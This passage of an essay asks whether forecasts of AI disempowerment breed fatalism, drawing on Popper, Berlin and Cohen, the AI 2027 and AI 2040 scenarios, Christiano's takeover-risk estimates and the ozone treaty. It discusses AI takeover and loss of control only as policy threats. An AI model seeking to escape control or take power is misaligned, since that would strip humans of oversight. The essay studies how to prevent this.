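Chrysippus shows that "it will happen" does not mean "it will happen whatever anyone does". If disempowerment results from the choices of companies and governments, it depends on those choices. But a patient has a reason to call a doctor only because she does not know how her illness will end. If a reliable oracle had told her that she would die of it, a doctor could ease her pain but not save her. A person who accepts that disempowerment is inevitable is in the same position as a patient who believes the oracle, and Chrysippus can offer him little except the thought that his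 own choices are among the causes.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because predicting a discovery in detail would amount to making it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper accepted that societies show trends, but he held that a trend depends on conditions and may stop when they change. Applied to AI, his argument undermines both certainty that humans will be disempowered and certainty that they won't, because researchers may discover a way to keep superintelligence under control, or a way to build it cheaply in secret.

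Popper also distinguished two kinds of useful prediction. One tells people that something is coming, such as a typhoon, and the other tells them how to build a shelter that will withstand it. Kulveit and his co-authors say more about how competitive pressures could disempower people than about how people could resist those pressures.

In his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability*, Isaiah Berlin was more concerned with responsibility. He argued that anyone who really believed in determinism would have to give up praise and blame as people ordinarily understand them, and that hardly anyone does. He did not claim to have refuted determinism. He also thought that talk of vast impersonal forces lets people escape blame for what they choose to do. This is a good answer to an engineer who says the market made him build something dangerous. But it does not show that the danger was avoidable, because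 a person can be to blame for joining a race he could not have stopped.

Marxists faced the opposite puzzle, because they called on workers to fight for a revolution they considered inevitable. G. A. Cohen, in *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988), explained that the two beliefs are compatible if the revolution is inevitable because of what workers will do. An army may be so strong and determined that its victory is certain, but its soldiers still have to fight. People may also act to make an inevitable event come sooner or hurt less, as Marx suggested when he wrote of shortening and lessening the birth pangs of a new society.

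Cohen's explanation is much less helpful to people who dread the outcome. The workers' struggle helps make their revolution inevitable, but if disempowerment were inevitable, resistance to it would be bound to fail. His reasoning suits Mechanize's founders, who welcome full automation and hire people to speed it up. Opponents could still try to delay the loss of control or make it less cruel, and either might be well worth doing, but only Popper gives them a reason to try to prevent it.

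### A determinist who is alarmed

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, treats determinism as a reason for alarm about AI, whereas critics tend to assume that determinism makes people complacent. It argues that how a society produces things largely determines how people live. Rice fields need shared irrigation, for example, while wheat suits family farms. It therefore warns against relying on governments to treat citizens well once governments no longer need their work.

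The author responds to Mechanize's image of a stream flowing into a valley by pointing out that a lot of water is not in the ocean. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for over a million years. The Amish, who limit their use of modern technology, still exist. The Amish example is weaker than it looks, because they live inside a powerful country that defends them, and the author admits that under feudalism stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society.

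The author also argues that how a change happens matters even when the outcome is fixed. Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. But most people in those countries came to want independence. A gentler transition to permanent disempowerment would still be better, but it would end in the same loss.

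The author concludes that people who speed up AI should not pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity", because they leave society less time to prepare. But recognizing competitive pressure does not lead the author to resist it in every case. The author does not want America to stop AI progress on its own, and wants driverless cars sooner because they would save lives.

### Forecasts written to be prevented

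In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They also say that millions of people read it, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance. Its depiction of a race between the United States and China invited the charge that it would teach officials to race.

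AI 2027 was presented as an attempt to predict accurately, not as a recommendation, and was meant to start a conversation about steering towards a better future. But readers can draw conclusions that a forecaster did not intend. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He may well have thought this before reading the scenario, but its warning about a race had not persuaded him that anyone could leave the race.

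The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), addressed that gap. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries improve their systems slowly and safely over perhaps a decade.

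The plan is specific enough for readers to criticise its details. One objected that limits on giant data centres would not be enough if researchers published a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may publish. Someone pointed out in reply that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would keep both governments in the agreement once they knew of a method so efficient that either could use it in secret. These questions are hard, but people can work on them, whereas Kulveit's readers felt they could not do that with his argument.

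The plan deals with takeover much better than with gradual disempowerment. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even with the slowdown, which is exactly the condition Kulveit and his co-authors fear. The plan also aims to spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible, but people would have to do both after losing most of their bargaining power as workers.

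Paul Christiano presented both the warning and the remedies in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He immediately added that any figure for that risk is a subjective opinion and depends on what people do. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists the subjects of the last lecture, on governance, as scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation.

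In the lectures he gave roughly even odds of a takeover on the fastest path, but Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. The gap between these estimates does not measure how much caution could achieve, because the even odds have no stated date and he gave the lower figures before AI's rapid advances in mathematics in October, which alarmed him.

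Christiano also names the competitive pressure, saying that people and nations run a risk if they do not use powerful AI while others do (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Patel's *We could be 12 months away* (2026) summarises one of his proposals that follows from this, which is that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the American laboratories would no longer be able to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

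The argument for naming competitive pressures is most persuasive here, because someone who had heard only that AI is dangerous would not guess that better security could make it easier to stop. The proposal has limits, since Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. A company that understands the pressure is also still subject to it. Amodei, for example, wrote about a commercial race to the bottom while running one of the competing companies.

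### The warning about ozone

People have acted on a forecast of global harm before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol sprays and refrigerators, would rise and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. Manufacturers resisted wider limits for years.

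Warnings about the ozone layer helped to prevent the destruction they predicted. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the hole. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments phased them out, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing, it would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to close around then.

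The warning about CFCs took 13 years to produce a treaty, and it was not enough on its own. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries to switch. A firm that gave up CFCs therefore had less reason to fear that a foreign rival would undercut it. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed it when it expected regulation. Scientists could also detect cheating from air samples. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall.

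AI is a harder case in nearly every respect. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas some AI companies sell little besides AI. Air sampling can detect secret CFC emissions but not secret AI training. Still, the ozone case suggests that frightening forecasts do not have to make people give up, and that forecasters should not wait for a complete solution before issuing them. In 1974 nobody had drafted the treaty and many uses of CFCs had no good substitute, but Molina and Rowland could say which gases people would have to stop releasing.

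### A diagnosis without a cure

Critics can reply that Kulveit and his co-authors cannot say anything so simple, because they admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. If a doctor describes a fatal illness in detail and then says that research into treatment would be welcome, some patients will stop taking care of themselves. A senior employee of a large technology company, whose job now depended on AI, had sent one reader of Kulveit's post a link to the paper, with a message that was roughly "we are totally screwed". The reader did not mention the sender doing anything else about it.

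Experiments on health warnings give the critics some support. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave final-year Yale students frightening or milder leaflets about tetanus, all of which recommended a free vaccination. Some students also received a suggestion to plan when they would go and a map showing the campus health centre, though most must already have known where it was. About 28 per cent of the students given the suggestion and map got vaccinated, compared with 3 per cent of those given only a leaflet. Each group had only about 30 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large. The more frightening leaflet changed students' stated intentions but made little difference to how many got vaccinated.

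Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues examined a much larger body of evidence in 2015, combining experiments on more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages generally did change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they told people that they could do something effective, but the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. A warning without a remedy therefore seems more likely to have no effect than to do harm. But most of these messages concerned dangers that a person can avoid alone, by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking, and nobody can avoid disempowerment alone. Helplessness may be a bigger danger where each person's effort depends on everyone else's.

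A warning can therefore be useful without offering a complete cure, but it has to name a decision that could go differently, who could make it, and how people would know whether it had helped. A forecaster can meet these conditions and still be very pessimistic. Christiano tells laboratory heads to protect their models before they improve them further, and outside experts could test the protection. Kulveit and his co-authors meet the conditions only in part. They cannot say what a government should do when AI's share of national income passes 50 per cent, although a statistics office could start measuring that share next year. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that "we cannot stop" superintelligence "at this point" named no decision. If he had said which choices had ruled out the alternatives, and who had made them, his listeners could at least have asked whether anyone could still reverse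 those choices.
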